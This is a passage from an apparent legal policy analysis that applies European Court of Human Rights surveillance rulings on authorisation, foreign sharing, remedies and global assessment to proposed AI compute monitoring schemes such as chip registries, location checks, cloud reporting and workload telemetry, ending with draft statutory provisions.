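In 2018, a Chamber considered that supervision made up for these weaknesses. The Grand Chamber disagreed because the Swedish Inspectorate checked whether the agency obeyed the law, and the law contained no rule about weighing privacy before sharing records. A compute monitoring law with a strong supervisor would have the same problem if it gave the supervisor no rule to enforce. The gap in Swedish law was one of three defects that led the Court to find a violation by 15 votes to 2, according to its press release,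 *Insufficient safeguards in bulk signals-intelligence gathering risked arbitrariness and abuse* (2021).

Soon after the ruling, Mark Klamberg argued in Verfassungsblog's *Big Brother’s Little, More Dangerous Brother* (2021) that all three defects were "solvable" and that the Court should have examined what the Swedish agency did in practice. He was right that Sweden could fix the law. The Swedish Ministry for Foreign Affairs' *Action Report* (2024) includes the new rule on transferring personal data, in force since July 2024. A transfer must be necessary for the agency's work in international intelligence and security cooperation, the recipient must guarantee sufficient protection, and the transfer must not disproportionately breach the person's privacy.

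The Committee of Ministers, made up of government representatives, checks whether states carry out the Court's judgments. It considered the reforms sufficient and closed the case in June 2025, according to the Council of Europe's *Sweden* (2025). The Court itself has not ruled on the new text. Klamberg's complaint about practice still applies, because requiring officials to weigh privacy achieves little if they always reach the same answer.

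The Swedish rule is a good model for compute records about people, but it gives companies little protection. The Swedish Ministry for Foreign Affairs explains that the rule covers a company's correspondence only if the correspondence contains personal data. An agency using the same wording could send a company's source code to a foreign government without having to weigh the company's interests.

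### Receiving material from foreign services

A government could also avoid its own safeguards by asking another country to do the monitoring. In *Big Brother Watch*, the European Court of Human Rights held that the Convention would be worthless if states could get around it this way. A request to a country outside the Convention must therefore have a basis in accessible domestic law, with clear rules on when officials may make it and effective guarantees against such evasion.

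Once the material arrives, the receiving state needs adequate safeguards for examining, using, storing, passing on and deleting it. An independent body must supervise the system, and independent review must be possible afterwards. But the Court did not require an independent body to approve the request.

British services could normally request intercepted messages only if they already had a British warrant for those messages. In exceptional cases a minister could personally approve a request without a warrant, but the government said this had never happened. The European Court of Human Rights found no violation, by 12 votes to 5, according to its press release *UK surveillance regime* (2021).

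Four of the dissenting judges wrote that a rule against circumvention is a safeguard only if someone independent makes sure officials follow it. They also pointed out that the minister who approved the requests was no more independent here than when he approved GCHQ's own interception, which the Court had just condemned. Pinto de Albuquerque gave the example of a message between two Londoners that travels through an American server. If GCHQ intercepts it as it leaves Britain, an independent body must have authorised the operation. If the American National Security Agency intercepts it at the other end of the cable and gives GCHQ a copy, no such authorisation is needed.

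It is hard to see why the Londoners should have less protection in the second case. The majority's best answer is probably that British requests concerned specified individuals, and that the Court had already accepted ministerial approval for targeted interception in *Kennedy*. This answer would not apply to an agency that asked for foreign compute records in bulk.

### From a European agency to an international registry

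The Netherlands might send an international registry the identifier, owner and location of 50,000 AI chips, including some that belong to sole traders. This would be an act of the Dutch state, so the Convention would apply if the entries concerned anyone's private life. The Court wrote its conditions on transfers for material from bulk interception. They expressly cover transfers to international organisations, but applying them to registry entries is an inference. A list of companies' chips might need much less protection or fall outside Article 8.

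The condition on further disclosure would cause the most difficulty, because an international registry exists partly to let its members see one another's entries, and some members may have poor safeguards. Nobody could sue the registry itself in Strasbourg, so the Dutch authorities would have to settle the rules on access before sending any records.

One solution is to send only each chip's identifier and country, and keep the owners' names in The Hague. If the same identifier appeared on the Dutch and Polish lists, the registry's staff would ask both governments to investigate. Dutch officials would send a name only if the investigation required it, and could weigh the owner's privacy first. Other members would still see roughly how many chips the Netherlands has, which is the main information needed for a treaty on computing power.

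A government that copied Sweden's new rule would also have to check who may receive the records. The rule normally allows transfers only to intelligence or security bodies, and a chip registry might not be one. However, the Swedish government can authorise other recipients.

### From the United States to a European agency

Suppose German customs investigators ask the US Commerce Department for the results of location checks on a Munich reseller's chips. In *Big Brother Watch*, the Court considered that interference by the receiving state could lie only in the request and in its later handling of the material. Germany would therefore have to justify its request and its handling of the results, but asking for the results would not make it responsible for the American checks.

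The Court's test for foreign material applies to intercepted communications and material that might come from interception. Location results do not fall into either category, so the Court might apply a more general test of whether German law protects people against arbitrary requests. The ban on circumvention would very probably still apply, because the reason for it is the same. If German law required officials to delete successful location checks after thirty days, they should not be able to ask the US government for two years of those results.

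A permanent login to the American database would not avoid these rules. The Court mentioned direct access to foreign databases as another possible way around the Convention and said that it also needs independent supervision. The Court's test covers only requested material, so it is less clear what happens if the Commerce Department sends a list that nobody in Germany requested. Storing names from that list would still be an interference, so German law should also have rules for storing them.

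Supervision could also conflict with a custom among intelligence services. The French government told the Court that a service may not pass a partner's information to a third party without the partner's consent. German law should make clear that the supervisor is not a third party for this purpose. Otherwise, the Commerce Department could prevent the supervisor from seeing the records by refusing consent.

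### From chips in Europe to the US government

In the third case, Nvidia's software collects location data from chips in Frankfurt, and Nvidia gives the data to the Commerce Department. No German authority requires this, helps with it or receives the results. A complaint against Nvidia or the United States would fail because neither is a party to the Convention. Germany is a party, but it has done nothing that would count as an interference.

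The reasoning in *Big Brother Watch* supports this conclusion, though the Court has not decided such a case. Even where British services had asked for American material, the Court did not hold the United Kingdom responsible for the interception. It might have done so if the United Kingdom had controlled the foreign service or knowingly helped it break international law. A government that merely knows about Nvidia's reports is much less involved than that.

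The result would probably change if Germany passed a law requiring data centres to install the software, or if its officials took American inspectors into a building. Germany would then be responsible for its own part in the monitoring. It would also be responsible if it later asked the United States for the data.

A customer in Frankfurt would have to make the harder argument that Germany had failed in its duty to protect her privacy. Her case would be somewhat stronger than one about interception in America, because the monitoring takes place in Germany, which can regulate it. No known ruling goes this far for compute data, and a claim about a chip's location would be weak if the data revealed nothing about her. Privacy International's *Judgment says that UK cannot digitally spy on people outside its borders* reports that the Court has held the United Kingdom accountable for spying on people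 abroad, but that ruling would not help her because a Convention state did the spying in that case.

As a result, Europeans have more protection from the Strasbourg court if their own government joins an American scheme than if it stays out. A government that wanted to avoid legal trouble might therefore prefer to stay out, even though joining could bring the monitoring under independent supervision.

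### Trade secrets and the whereabouts of data centres

Compute records can be sensitive even when they reveal little about any person. Telemetry might help a competitor work out how a developer trains its models, and a list of buildings with the number of chips in each would help a saboteur. A foreign government that received such records could pass them to its own companies, and a later ruling could not undo that disclosure.

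The case law gives only limited support for treating trade secrets or the locations of data centres as specially confidential. The Court requires extra care for "material requiring special confidentiality", but its only example is confidential journalistic material. The words "such as" before that example leave room for others, but no known ruling has added either of these. Sweden's signals agency must destroy some information about journalists' sources and religious confession, but no similar rule covers business secrets.

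A company's best argument would again be that the material included its correspondence, but a building's address and a count of its chips contain none. The company might also rely on the Convention's protection of property, which the Court has applied to trade marks, though it is uncertain whether that would cover this kind of disclosure. If the telemetry included a newspaper's files, the rule on journalistic material could apply directly.

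Lawmakers should protect these records anyway. They could let officials send a region instead of an address, give chip counts as broad ranges, and forbid the recipient from sharing the information with any company. EU energy law already keeps figures for individual data centres confidential, so European governments are used to separating site-level figures from less specific ones. Source code and model weights should stay in the country where inspectors examined them, unless an independent body agrees that a foreign partner needs more than the inspectors' conclusions.

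## Remedies after the fact

An agency may store a wrong record or send it abroad before anyone notices the mistake. The eighth criterion therefore requires the law to provide for independent review after the event and to give the reviewing body powers to deal with breaches. Routine inspections are not enough, because inspectors read a sample of files and may never open the one that harmed a particular person.

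People cannot complain about monitoring they don't know about, so the state must either notify them once it is safe to do so or open its complaints procedure to anyone who suspects monitoring.

### Notification or an open complaints body

German law required the authorities to notify people they had monitored as soon as doing so would no longer endanger the purpose of the surveillance, and the independent G 10 Commission could decide whether to notify them. The Court approved of this system in *Klass* and *Weber and Saravia*, but it does not require notification in every case. It explained in *Roman Zakharov v. Russia* that a threat can last for years or even decades after the monitoring stops, and that a notice might reveal an agency's methods or its agents.

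A duty to notify can also have no effect in practice. Swedish law allowed for telling people that the signals agency had used search terms directly related to them, but because of secrecy this had never happened. In *Big Brother Watch*, the European Court of Human Rights set these conditions for the complaints body of a state that does not notify people:

- it must be independent of the executive, though it need not be a court;
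- its procedure must be fair and, as far as possible, adversarial, so that each side can answer the other's case;
- it must give reasons for its decisions;
- its decisions must bind the agency, including orders to stop unlawful monitoring and to destroy material that the agency obtained or kept unlawfully.

### Remedies that required proof

Russia had many complaints procedures, but almost all were useless to someone who only suspected that the authorities were listening. The authorities never notified anyone of an interception. People could ask for information about intercepted material only if they already knew the facts of the interception, and only in limited cases, such as when the authorities had not charged them. The authorities could disclose very little because the methods, the officials involved and the data collected were all state secrets.

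In the civil courts, the complainant had to prove that the interception had taken place, and Roman Zakharov lost because he could not. The Russian government gave the Strasbourg court several domestic rulings as evidence that the remedies worked. All but one concerned searches or seizures that the person had known about at the time, and in the other a woman had learned of the interception through criminal proceedings against her. The Court concluded that the remedies were open only to people who already had information about the interception of their communications.

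A compute law could easily repeat this mistake. A clause might allow customers to "appeal against any report made under this Act", but a customer who has never heard of the report cannot give its date or explain what is wrong with it.

Criminal trials do not solve the problem either, since a customer who is never prosecuted has no trial at which to challenge the monitoring. Even for a customer who is prosecuted, according to the European Court of Human Rights' case-law summary, raising covert surveillance at trial is not, in principle, an effective remedy if the court can rule only on the fairness of using the evidence.

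### The British tribunal

The United Kingdom met the eighth criterion because of its Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about the intelligence services. Anyone who believed the services had monitored them could apply without evidence. A High Court judge presided, and the other members had to be former senior judges or lawyers with at least ten years' experience. Officials had to give the tribunal any document it needed, however secret. It could cancel warrants, order the destruction of records and award compensation, and it published its legal rulings.

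In 2013, ten human rights organisations complained to the tribunal that the British services had intercepted their messages and had also received them from the United States. The government would neither confirm nor deny this, so the tribunal, with the parties' agreement, assumed that both things had happened and considered whether they would have been lawful.

The tribunal held a five-day public hearing in July 2014, then a closed one in September to examine GCHQ's unpublished internal rules. The organisations objected that the closed hearing was unfair. In their absence, a lawyer acting as Counsel to the Tribunal presented arguments from their side and identified documents the government should disclose. The government agreed to release some of the material, and rules on requesting foreign intelligence were later added to the public code of practice. The tribunal thus made the law clearer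 without revealing whom the services were monitoring.

In *Big Brother Watch*, the European Court of Human Rights called the tribunal a "robust judicial remedy". But the applicants had not disputed its effectiveness, so the Court had little reason to look for weaknesses. One weakness is that British law let the tribunal tell an unsuccessful complainant only that it had made no determination in his favour. That could mean either that nobody had monitored him or that somebody had done so lawfully.

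### Why the Swedish Inspectorate failed

Anyone, regardless of nationality or residence, could ask Sweden's Foreign Intelligence Inspectorate to check whether the signals agency had intercepted their communications. The Inspectorate had to investigate, and could use its usual powers if it found a breach. But in *Centrum för rättvisa*, the European Court of Human Rights found two defects in this procedure.

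The Inspectorate gave the agency access to the cables and supervised how the agency chose search terms, analysed material and deleted it. If a complaint concerned one of those steps, the Inspectorate might have to judge its own earlier work. The Court thought the Inspectorate might be tempted to overlook a mistake to avoid criticism. Sweden's National Audit Office could audit the Inspectorate, but there was no evidence that the Office had ever examined how it handled individual complaints.

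The other defect was that complainants received no reasons. The Inspectorate told them only that it had carried out an investigation. The Court would apparently have accepted secret reasons if a security-cleared lawyer could read them, but Sweden did not provide secret reasons either. Complainants could also go to the Parliamentary Ombudsmen or the Chancellor of Justice, who could start criminal or disciplinary proceedings, but neither offered an adversarial procedure leading to a reasoned and binding decision.

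The Court cited the British tribunal as proof that a state can protect secrecy and still provide a better remedy than Sweden's, so the Swedish government could hardly argue that secrecy made one impossible. The defects in Sweden's remedies also mattered more because the Court knew little about how Sweden approved searches for individuals or applied its deletion rules in practice.

The same conflict could arise in compute monitoring if one authority both ran the location checks and heard appeals against failed results. Similarly, an authority that held the encryption keys to telemetry should not hear complaints about that telemetry.

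### Who may complain without proof

The Strasbourg court normally reviews a law only if the applicant shows that it directly affected him. Secret surveillance is an exception, because a state could otherwise avoid all challenges by keeping its targets unaware. Under the test in *Zakharov*, the Court considers whether the law could apply to the applicant, either because he belongs to a group the law targets or because it covers all users of a service. It then considers the remedies available in his country. If they are ineffective, he does not have to show that he was at any particular risk.

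Five people passed this test in *Pietrzak and Bychawska-Siniarska and Others v. Poland*. One was the chair of the Warsaw Bar, and the others worked for or advised non-governmental organisations. In 2017 they complained to the prime minister and the heads of the police and intelligence services, who replied that their methods were confidential. According to the European Court of Human Rights' press release, *Right to respect for private life of applicants who complained about Polish ...* (2024), practically any telephone or internet user in Poland could come under surveillance without ever finding out. Because there was no effective remedy, the law's existence alone counted as an interference.

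The Court also thought that prior approval by Polish judges should be backed by later review, such as a remedy for people who feared they had been under surveillance but had never been prosecuted. Poland had no such remedy, and its authorities had no duty to tell people they had been under surveillance, even when telling them would have done no harm.

By analogy, a large cloud customer could probably challenge a secret reporting law without proving that anyone had reported her. Egan and Heim's scheme covers only very large customers, so a challenge to it by a student who rented a single chip might fail. A good complaints body would also help the government defend the law in Strasbourg, because applicants would then have to show that their own situation put them at risk of being reported.

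### Complaints from abroad

Cloud customers often live in a different country from the chips they rent, so it matters whether people abroad can complain about surveillance. *Wieder and Guarnieri v. the United Kingdom* (European Court of Human Rights, 2023) concerned two men, living in Florida and Berlin, who believed that British intelligence services had intercepted their messages. They had complained to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal during a campaign that Privacy International describes in *(Still) Challenging mass interception from outside the UK*. In May 2016 the tribunal refused to investigate, because they lived abroad.

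Lexxion's *ECtHR Rules on UK Intelligence Services’ Surveillance* reports that the tribunal believed a state owed no Article 8 duty to two people outside its territory whose messages merely passed through it. The European Court of Human Rights disagreed, holding that the interference happens where the authorities intercept, search and use the messages, which in this case was the United Kingdom. It found a violation for the reasons it had given in *Big Brother Watch* and treated that finding as sufficient redress for the non-financial harm.

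This is in tension with the praise the tribunal received in 2021, after it had already turned these two men away. Sweden's much-criticised procedure was better, at least on this point.

After *Wieder and Guarnieri v. the United Kingdom* (2023), a customer in Brazil could argue that an interference took place in Ireland if an Irish agency searched the logs of a Dublin data centre. Brick Court Chambers' *UK's secret surveillance of overseas targets within Convention jurisdiction* (2023) predicts that the ruling will have lasting significance, but Strasbourg Observers (2023) called its treatment of jurisdiction "laconic and largely undertheorised". The ruling gives little guidance on records other than communications, such as totals of computing operations.

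A foreign customer would usually have to try the remedy available in the monitoring country before applying to the Court. In *A.L. and E.J. v. France* (2024), which concerned French data on British nationals, the Court rejected the complaint because the applicants had not used the remedy available in France, even though they lived outside the country.

### What each scheme needs

Chip owners normally know about their registry entries, so ordinary mistakes would not require a special tribunal. Owners need to be able to see their entries, have them corrected and appeal if officials refuse. European data protection law gives individuals, but not companies, the right to see and correct their data, so the registry law should cover all owners. If intelligence officers can search the registry secretly, owners would need an open complaints body for those searches.

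Secret high-risk reports are the main problem in cloud customer reporting. If a government barred cloud firms from telling customers about reports, it would have to notify customers later or provide a tribunal to which anyone could apply. The tribunal's orders should bind cloud firms as well as the government, because deleting the government's copy would not help much if every cloud firm that had shared the information still treated the customer as suspicious.

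Operators subject to location checks need a fast remedy above all, because a chip that fails a check may lose its supplier's support or, under a stricter law than Huizenga's, stop working. The surveillance cases set no deadline for a hearing, and the loss would be mainly financial, so an operator might do better to rely on the Convention's separate rights to property and a fair hearing.

Workload telemetry is hard to challenge when a secure processor reports only a yes or a no, because the processor discards the evidence a developer would need to prove the answer wrong. The law could let the developer repeat the check in front of an independent expert. A cloud firm's customers should also be able to complain, since they may not know the telemetry exists.

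### A hypothetical university cluster

Suppose a private university in Graz owns 512 AI chips. (A university that counted as part of the state could not bring a case in Strasbourg.) The law requires the chips to answer a server in Frankfurt within 15 milliseconds, because a reply in that time shows that they are at most 1,500 kilometres away. One night, cable repairs send the replies by a longer route, and they take 21 milliseconds. The chips could now be up to 2,100 kilometres away as far as the server can measure, although nobody has moved them.

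When the check fails, the registry marks the chips as possibly diverted, the supplier's software switches them off, and customs officers secretly open a file on Ana Kovač, the doctoral student who uses the cluster most.

The university most urgently needs to get the chips running again. With 512 chips idle, it loses 12,288 chip-hours a day. At an assumed price of €2 per chip-hour, that is nearly €25,000 a day, or about €4.5 million if an ordinary appeal takes six months. A hearing within two days would limit the loss to about €50,000.

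Collecting the evidence need not take long. A second server in Vienna could repeat the test, and a reply within 3 milliseconds would put the chips within 300 kilometres of that server. One fast reply would outweigh any number of slow ones, unless somebody had extracted the chips' keys, which an inspector could rule out by visiting the machine room.

The university would then ask for a correction to the registry. Officials should remove the mark and tell everyone they had sent it to, including the supplier and any foreign agency. If they refused, the university could appeal to a court, using the Vienna result as evidence.

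Neither remedy would help Kovač, who does not know about the file. Her chances depend on which national model the law follows:

| Model | What Kovač must know before she can act | What she could expect |
|---|---|---|
| **German notification** | Nothing | A letter once notice is safe, after which she could go to court |
| **British tribunal** | Nothing for certain; a suspicion is enough | An order to delete the file if it is unlawful; otherwise, only a statement that she has not won |
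| **Swedish Inspectorate**, as the Court examined it | Nothing for certain; a suspicion is enough | Deletion if the Inspectorate found a breach, but a letter saying only that it had investigated |
| **Russian courts** | Enough to prove that the monitoring took place | Probably dismissal |

Kovač might lose even at the British tribunal. The officers may have had good reason to look into a cluster that seemed to have moved 2,000 kilometres. Her stronger complaint would be that they kept the file after the Vienna test had explained the apparent move.

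### Would notice help smugglers?

The usual objection to notification is that it warns the guilty. A smuggler who learns that a cloud firm has reported him can move his work elsewhere, and a notice to one company may alert others in the same network long after the agency has ended its investigation. The objection is serious, and the Court gave much the same reason in *Zakharov* for not requiring notice in every case. But it is a weak reason not to tell operators about failed location checks when the chips have already stopped working.

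The British model avoids most of the problem. If a smuggler under lawful monitoring and a customer whom nobody has monitored both complain, the tribunal tells each that it has made no determination in their favour, so the smuggler learns nothing. A complainant can infer that the agency monitored her only if the tribunal finds that it did so unlawfully.

The drawback is that innocent customers learn nothing either. The tribunal also helps only people who think to complain, and someone in Kovač's position might never suspect that a file exists. A government could therefore open the tribunal to everyone and also normally notify people once their files are closed. If the agency wanted to stay silent, it would have to explain why to an independent body each year. The Court has not said that a state must provide both remedies, but doing so would be far easier for a scheme covering a few thousand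 large customers than for an agency that intercepts the messages of millions.

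## Weighing the safeguards together: results for each scheme

A compute monitoring law might have an excellent supervisor but no deletion rule, or a good deletion rule but nowhere for people to complain. The Strasbourg judges decide whether such a mixture is acceptable by judging the surveillance regime as a whole, which is called a global assessment. Strengths can make up for some weaknesses.

In *Big Brother Watch*, the European Court of Human Rights said it would focus on whether national law contains sufficient guarantees against abuse and whether end-to-end safeguards cover the process. It also considers how the system works in practice, including the checks on those who run it and any evidence of actual abuse.

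Sweden's Inspectorate could order the signals agency to stop improper collection, but on many other matters it could only make recommendations. In *Centrum för rättvisa*, the European Court of Human Rights accepted this because national auditors had found in 2015 that the agency took the Inspectorate's suggestions seriously. In 2011, for example, the Inspectorate proposed a change to the agency's rules on destroying data, and the agency made it that year. A government with a new telemetry scheme would have no such record, so the Court would have to rely mainly on the text of the law.

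### Which gaps were decisive

The British and Swedish laws both had more gaps than the ones that lost the case:

| State | Gap in the law | How much it mattered |
|---|---|---|
| **United Kingdom** | Broad grounds for bulk warrants | Tolerated, subject to the other safeguards |
| | Power to share material "likely to become necessary" | Tolerated, because only vetted people who needed the material could receive it |
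| | No ministerial approval for searching communications data about people in Britain | Not decisive, because analysts recorded their reasons and the Commissioner could audit them |
| | Actual retention periods missing from the public rules | Criticised, but not among the fundamental defects |
| | No independent authorisation, no categories of selectors in warrant applications, and no prior approval for selectors linked to individuals | Decisive |
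| **Sweden** | Duty to log searches only in internal instructions | Tolerated, because the Inspectorate supervised all the agency's work |
| | No express duty to cancel an operation that was no longer needed | Tolerated, because the Inspectorate or the authority that had requested the intelligence could act |
| | No general rule on deleting non-personal material | Among the three listed shortcomings, but with limited potential for harm |
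| | No duty to weigh privacy before sending material abroad | Decisive |
| | No effective complaints procedure | Decisive |

In most cases where the Court tolerated a missing safeguard, another safeguard served the same purpose, while the decisive gaps had no adequate substitute. The Court has not stated this as a principle, but it is probably the best guide to what the Court will accept.

The stage at which a gap occurs also matters. The Court considers surveillance more intrusive as it proceeds, and could not reconcile Sweden's weak remedy with that view. It was satisfied with the main features of the Swedish system and thought Sweden had stayed within what was necessary in most respects, but still found a violation.

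Going by the Swedish case, a telemetry law that required a judge's approval every six months and regular inspections, but had no complaints body, would probably fail. A law with a rather broad ground, such as "threats to national security from AI", would have a better chance if it had a good complaints body and every other procedural safeguard, because the Court has said other safeguards can compensate for broad grounds.

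### Objections to the global assessment

Judge Pinto de Albuquerque agreed that the British interception regime violated the Convention, but in his separate opinion, he rejected most of the Court's reasoning. He pointed out that the majority used terms such as "must", "imperative" and "minimum safeguards", but let states trade one safeguard against another. He concluded that no individual safeguard was really mandatory, and predicted that some secret services would take advantage of this.

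Judges Lemmens, Vehabović and Bošnjak similarly objected that the absence of any one minimum safeguard should automatically lead to a violation, however good the rest of the system was. Fixed limits would be stricter and easier to foresee, which matters in a field where the public knows little. They added that the eight criteria require a state to define its grounds for surveillance clearly but barely indicate which grounds are acceptable. An independent body that has to apply vague grounds will not be able to refuse many requests.

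The Swedish case supports the complaint about predictability. The Chamber and the Grand Chamber disagreed about whether supervision made up for the missing rule on transfers abroad, so officials drafting a telemetry law cannot be sure how the Court will weigh the law's defects.

Pinto de Albuquerque objected more broadly that the Court had treated mass surveillance as inevitable. He found the British government's argument circular: bulk interception could not require suspicion because it was untargeted, and it was untargeted because it did not require suspicion. By his count, 23 European states prohibited untargeted bulk interception, explicitly or implicitly, and only seven practised it. He accused the majority of accepting that whatever is useful is permissible. Some academic critics likewise think that a list of procedures makes mass surveillance respectable without testing whether it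 works.

This is a real danger for compute monitoring, because a telemetry law could provide for a judge, a supervisor and a tribunal even though nobody had shown that the readings helped to find dangerous models.

The Court justified its method in *Centrum för rättvisa* by saying that states organise surveillance differently and that it is not the Court's role to prescribe an ideal model. Some flexibility does seem necessary, since a fixed duty to notify people after surveillance, for example, would have counted against the United Kingdom despite its tribunal. But the Court could allow for such differences and still insist on certain results, such as an effective remedy of some kind. It already comes close to doing so by insisting on independent authorisation, which the British government's other safeguards could not replace.

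Centrum för rättvisa, the foundation that won the Swedish case, was much happier with the outcome than the dissenting judges were. Its head, Fredrik Bergman, said that surveillance was vital for safety but needed robust safeguards, and he welcomed the ruling for setting a clear path. Both governments lost, so the global assessment has been less lenient than its critics feared, at least in those cases. The critics have a stronger argument when they say that its results are hard to predict.

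### How a Swiss court applied the criteria

Switzerland's Federal Intelligence Service searches cross-border radio and cable traffic for information about events abroad. In 2017 the association Digitale Gesellschaft and seven individuals, including journalists and a lawyer, asked the service to stop. The Federal Administrative Court (Bundesverwaltungsgericht) recounts the earlier rulings in the case in *A-6444/2020* (2025). It dismissed the complaint in 2019 because the surveillance affected the complainants no more than anyone else. The Federal Supreme Court overturned that decision in December 2020, reasoning that people who cannot find out about particular measures against them must be able to have the whole system reviewed.

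The Federal Supreme Court also told the lower court to examine the statute, any internal guidelines, what the intelligence service did in practice, and how it was actually supervised. This is close to the Strasbourg method, but a national court is better placed to use it because it can look at confidential documents.

In November 2025 the lower court ruled that the system breached both the Swiss constitution and the Convention. According to the Federal Administrative Court's *Bulk interception of cross-border communication is not compatible with fundamental rights* (2025), a press release, the law passed on two points. It was sufficiently foreseeable when the service might monitor communications, and an independent court had to authorise the monitoring beforehand. The law failed on four:

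- it did not ensure that the service processed only relevant and accurate data;
- it did not protect journalists' sources or other privileged communications, such as those between lawyers and clients;
- it did not guarantee sufficiently effective supervision;
- it gave the people affected no sufficiently effective remedy afterwards.

In Switzerland, as in Sweden, good authorisation could not make up for weak review later. The Swiss court's own judges approve cable monitoring, so the court was assessing a safeguard it helped to provide. It still found the system as a whole unlawful.

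The finding about accuracy especially matters for location checks, because a slow reply can make a chip appear to have moved. A law that let officials act on such a result without verifying it would have a similar defect.

The Swiss Federal Administrative Court said that the surveillance should in principle end, but instead of stopping it at once, the court gave the legislature five years to fix the law, which was already under revision. The parties could appeal to the Federal Supreme Court.

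### The eight criteria applied to the four schemes

The table below applies the full list, by analogy, to one version of each scheme. For the chip registry and location checks, it uses Huizenga's text as if a European legislature had copied it. For cloud customer reporting, it uses Egan and Heim's scheme, and for workload telemetry, the designs by Petrie, Aarne and colleagues and by Shavit, which contain very little law.

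"Satisfiable by drafting" means that the proposal doesn't address a point, or addresses it too loosely, but a clause in the statute would fix this. "Not satisfied as proposed" means that the scheme also needs an independent body with the power to act.

| Criterion | Chip registry | Location checks | Cloud customer reporting | Workload telemetry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1. Grounds** | Satisfied: stopping diversion of controlled chips | Satisfied: confirming where chips are | Satisfiable by drafting: name the danger | Satisfiable by drafting: publish the rules the processor enforces |
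| **2. Who may be monitored** | Satisfiable by drafting: mention end-users | Satisfiable by drafting: criteria for choosing a check | Satisfiable by drafting: define "high-risk" | Satisfiable by drafting: protect smaller runs |
| **3. Authorisation** | Not applicable to routine entries: the statute fixes them | Not applicable to routine checks: open and barely intrusive | Not satisfied as proposed: nobody independent approves the profile | Not satisfied as proposed: no authorising body |
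| **4. Selection and use** | Satisfiable by drafting: limit searches by name | Satisfiable by drafting: limit use to diversion | Satisfiable by drafting: approve searches by name | Satisfiable by drafting: limit officials' questions |
| **5. Sharing** | Satisfiable by drafting: keep names at home | Satisfiable by drafting: weigh privacy first | Satisfiable by drafting: restrict sharing between firms | Satisfiable by drafting: keep code and weights at home |
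| **6. Time limits and deletion** | Satisfiable by drafting: limit for past owners | Satisfiable by drafting: delete successful results | Satisfiable by drafting: limits for each type of record | Satisfiable by drafting: keep only running totals |
| **7. Supervision** | Not satisfied as proposed: no outside supervisor | Not satisfied as proposed: no outside supervisor | Not satisfied as proposed: no supervisor with access to firms' files | Not satisfied as proposed: left to a later law |
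| **8. Review afterwards** | Not satisfied as proposed: little judicial review | Not satisfied as proposed: no appeal | Not satisfied as proposed: secret reports are hard to contest | Not satisfied as proposed: no way to retest an answer |

The number of failures in a column is a poor guide to the result, because the Court gives some failures more weight than others. Failing to mention end-users is a small defect, but the lack of a remedy was one of the reasons Sweden lost.

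**Chip registry.** A registry that copied Huizenga's text directly and named individuals would be doubtful even under the lighter test, because the text lacks the storage limit and independent supervision that the German law in *Breyer* had. With both safeguards and an ordinary appeal, the registry would very probably pass.

The full list of safeguards would matter mainly if intelligence officers searched the registry secretly, and in that case the copied text would very probably fail. A repaired version would need to require prior approval for searches about individuals and provide a complaints body open to anyone who suspected such a search. If the registry listed only companies, Article 8 might not apply to its entries.

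**Location checks** get the same marks as the registry, but the consequences are milder because the results reveal so little about people. They would probably pass the lighter test if the law included a retention limit and a quick way to contest a failed result. As proposed, they would fail the full list because they lack supervision and review, but the Court is unlikely to apply that list to chips that stay in a data centre.

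In **cloud customer reporting**, the weaknesses reinforce one another. The "high-risk" profile is vague, nobody independent approves it, and a customer may never learn that she matches it. The vague wording of the British certificates similarly worsened the lack of control over selectors. As proposed, the scheme would very probably fail the full list. Under the lighter test, the identity checks would probably pass if they had a retention period and independent supervision, but secret reports without a remedy would remain doubtful. A version with a published and independently approved profile, a supervisor and a tribunal could probably pass both tests.

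**Workload telemetry.** A duty to report only the total operations in a training run would probably pass the lighter test, provided the law fixed the threshold, the purpose and the deletion date. The full list of safeguards would probably apply to detailed readings of users' activity and to secret copying of code or data. The existing designs would fail the full list because it requires a supervisor, which hardware alone cannot provide. Under a good statute, a processor that reports only a yes or a no would have the best chance of passing.

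After *Podchasov*, the global assessment might not help a government that made cloud firms weaken encryption for every customer, however good its other safeguards were.

### Provisions for a chip registry

A European statute for a registry that includes individuals, and that intelligence officers may search secretly, would need to do the following:

1. List the chips it covers and what officials must record about each, and make the detection of unlawful export or diversion the only purpose.
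2. Name the agencies that may search the registry, and give each its own legal basis.
3. Require officials to log every search with a reason, and a second official to approve any search for an individual.
4. Delete a chip's entry on proof that its owner has scrapped it. Block an individual's name at the end of the calendar year after a sale, and set a final date for deleting it. Delete former corporate owners five years after each sale.
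5. Send only identifiers and countries to foreign partners by default. Allow an owner's name to follow only if this is necessary and proportionate and the recipient can protect it.
6. Give an independent supervisor full access to the logs and the power to order officials to stop a search or delete an entry.
7. Let every owner see an entry, have it corrected and appeal to a court, and require officials to pass corrections on to everyone who received the mistake.
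8. Open an independent complaints body to anyone who suspects a secret search, and make its decisions reasoned and binding.

Most of these provisions would place little burden on the registry, and corrections would make the records more useful. If the legislature barred intelligence officers from searching secretly, it could probably leave out the eighth provision and rely on ordinary appeals.

Three provisions have drawbacks. The purpose limit would make officials ignore evidence of tax fraud, and deleting former owners would make old chips harder to trace. Withholding names from foreign partners would slow investigations across several borders, and a smuggler who resells chips quickly through three countries might gain days or weeks from the delay.

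### Provisions for workload telemetry

A statute for detailed telemetry would need more, because it would probably face the full list:

1. State the danger that justifies monitoring, the threshold in operations and the method of counting them, all in public law.
2. List the permitted readings, and require independent approval before anyone adds another or updates the software that determines what chips report.
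3. Require an independent body to authorise monitoring for six months at most, after considering the data centres, types of chip and types of search involved. Each renewal should depend on what the monitoring has achieved.
4. Limit the questions that officials may put to a secure processor, and require recorded reasons and a second official's approval for any search linked to a named person.
5. Require approval from a judge or another independent body before a search aimed at journalists' or lawyers' confidential material.
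6. Delete detailed readings automatically after a short, published period, and keep only a running total for each customer until the run ends or the authorisation lapses.
7. Forbid any order that would weaken encryption for customers in general.
8. Keep code, training data and weights in the country, and share only conclusions unless an independent body agrees that more is necessary. Officials should weigh companies' correspondence as well as personal privacy.
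9. Give a supervisor with technical staff access to tamper-evident logs, and the power to stop collection.
10. Let a developer repeat a disputed check before an independent expert, and let anyone, including a cloud firm's customers, complain to a tribunal that can order deletion.

The fifth provision is stricter than the general rule for named people. The European Court of Human Rights compares a deliberate search for a journalist's confidential material with a search of the journalist's home or workplace, so a colleague's approval is not enough. Including lawyers is the cautious choice after the Swiss ruling. Neither rule would matter for a scheme that collected only totals.

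The encryption rule would probably weaken monitoring the most. Customers who hold their own keys could still hide what they were training, and the agency would often know only how much computing they had used. A public threshold would also weaken monitoring, since developers can stay just below it. Requiring independent approval for new readings would delay the agency's response whenever developers found a new way to disguise a run, although an emergency procedure with prompt review could shorten the delay.

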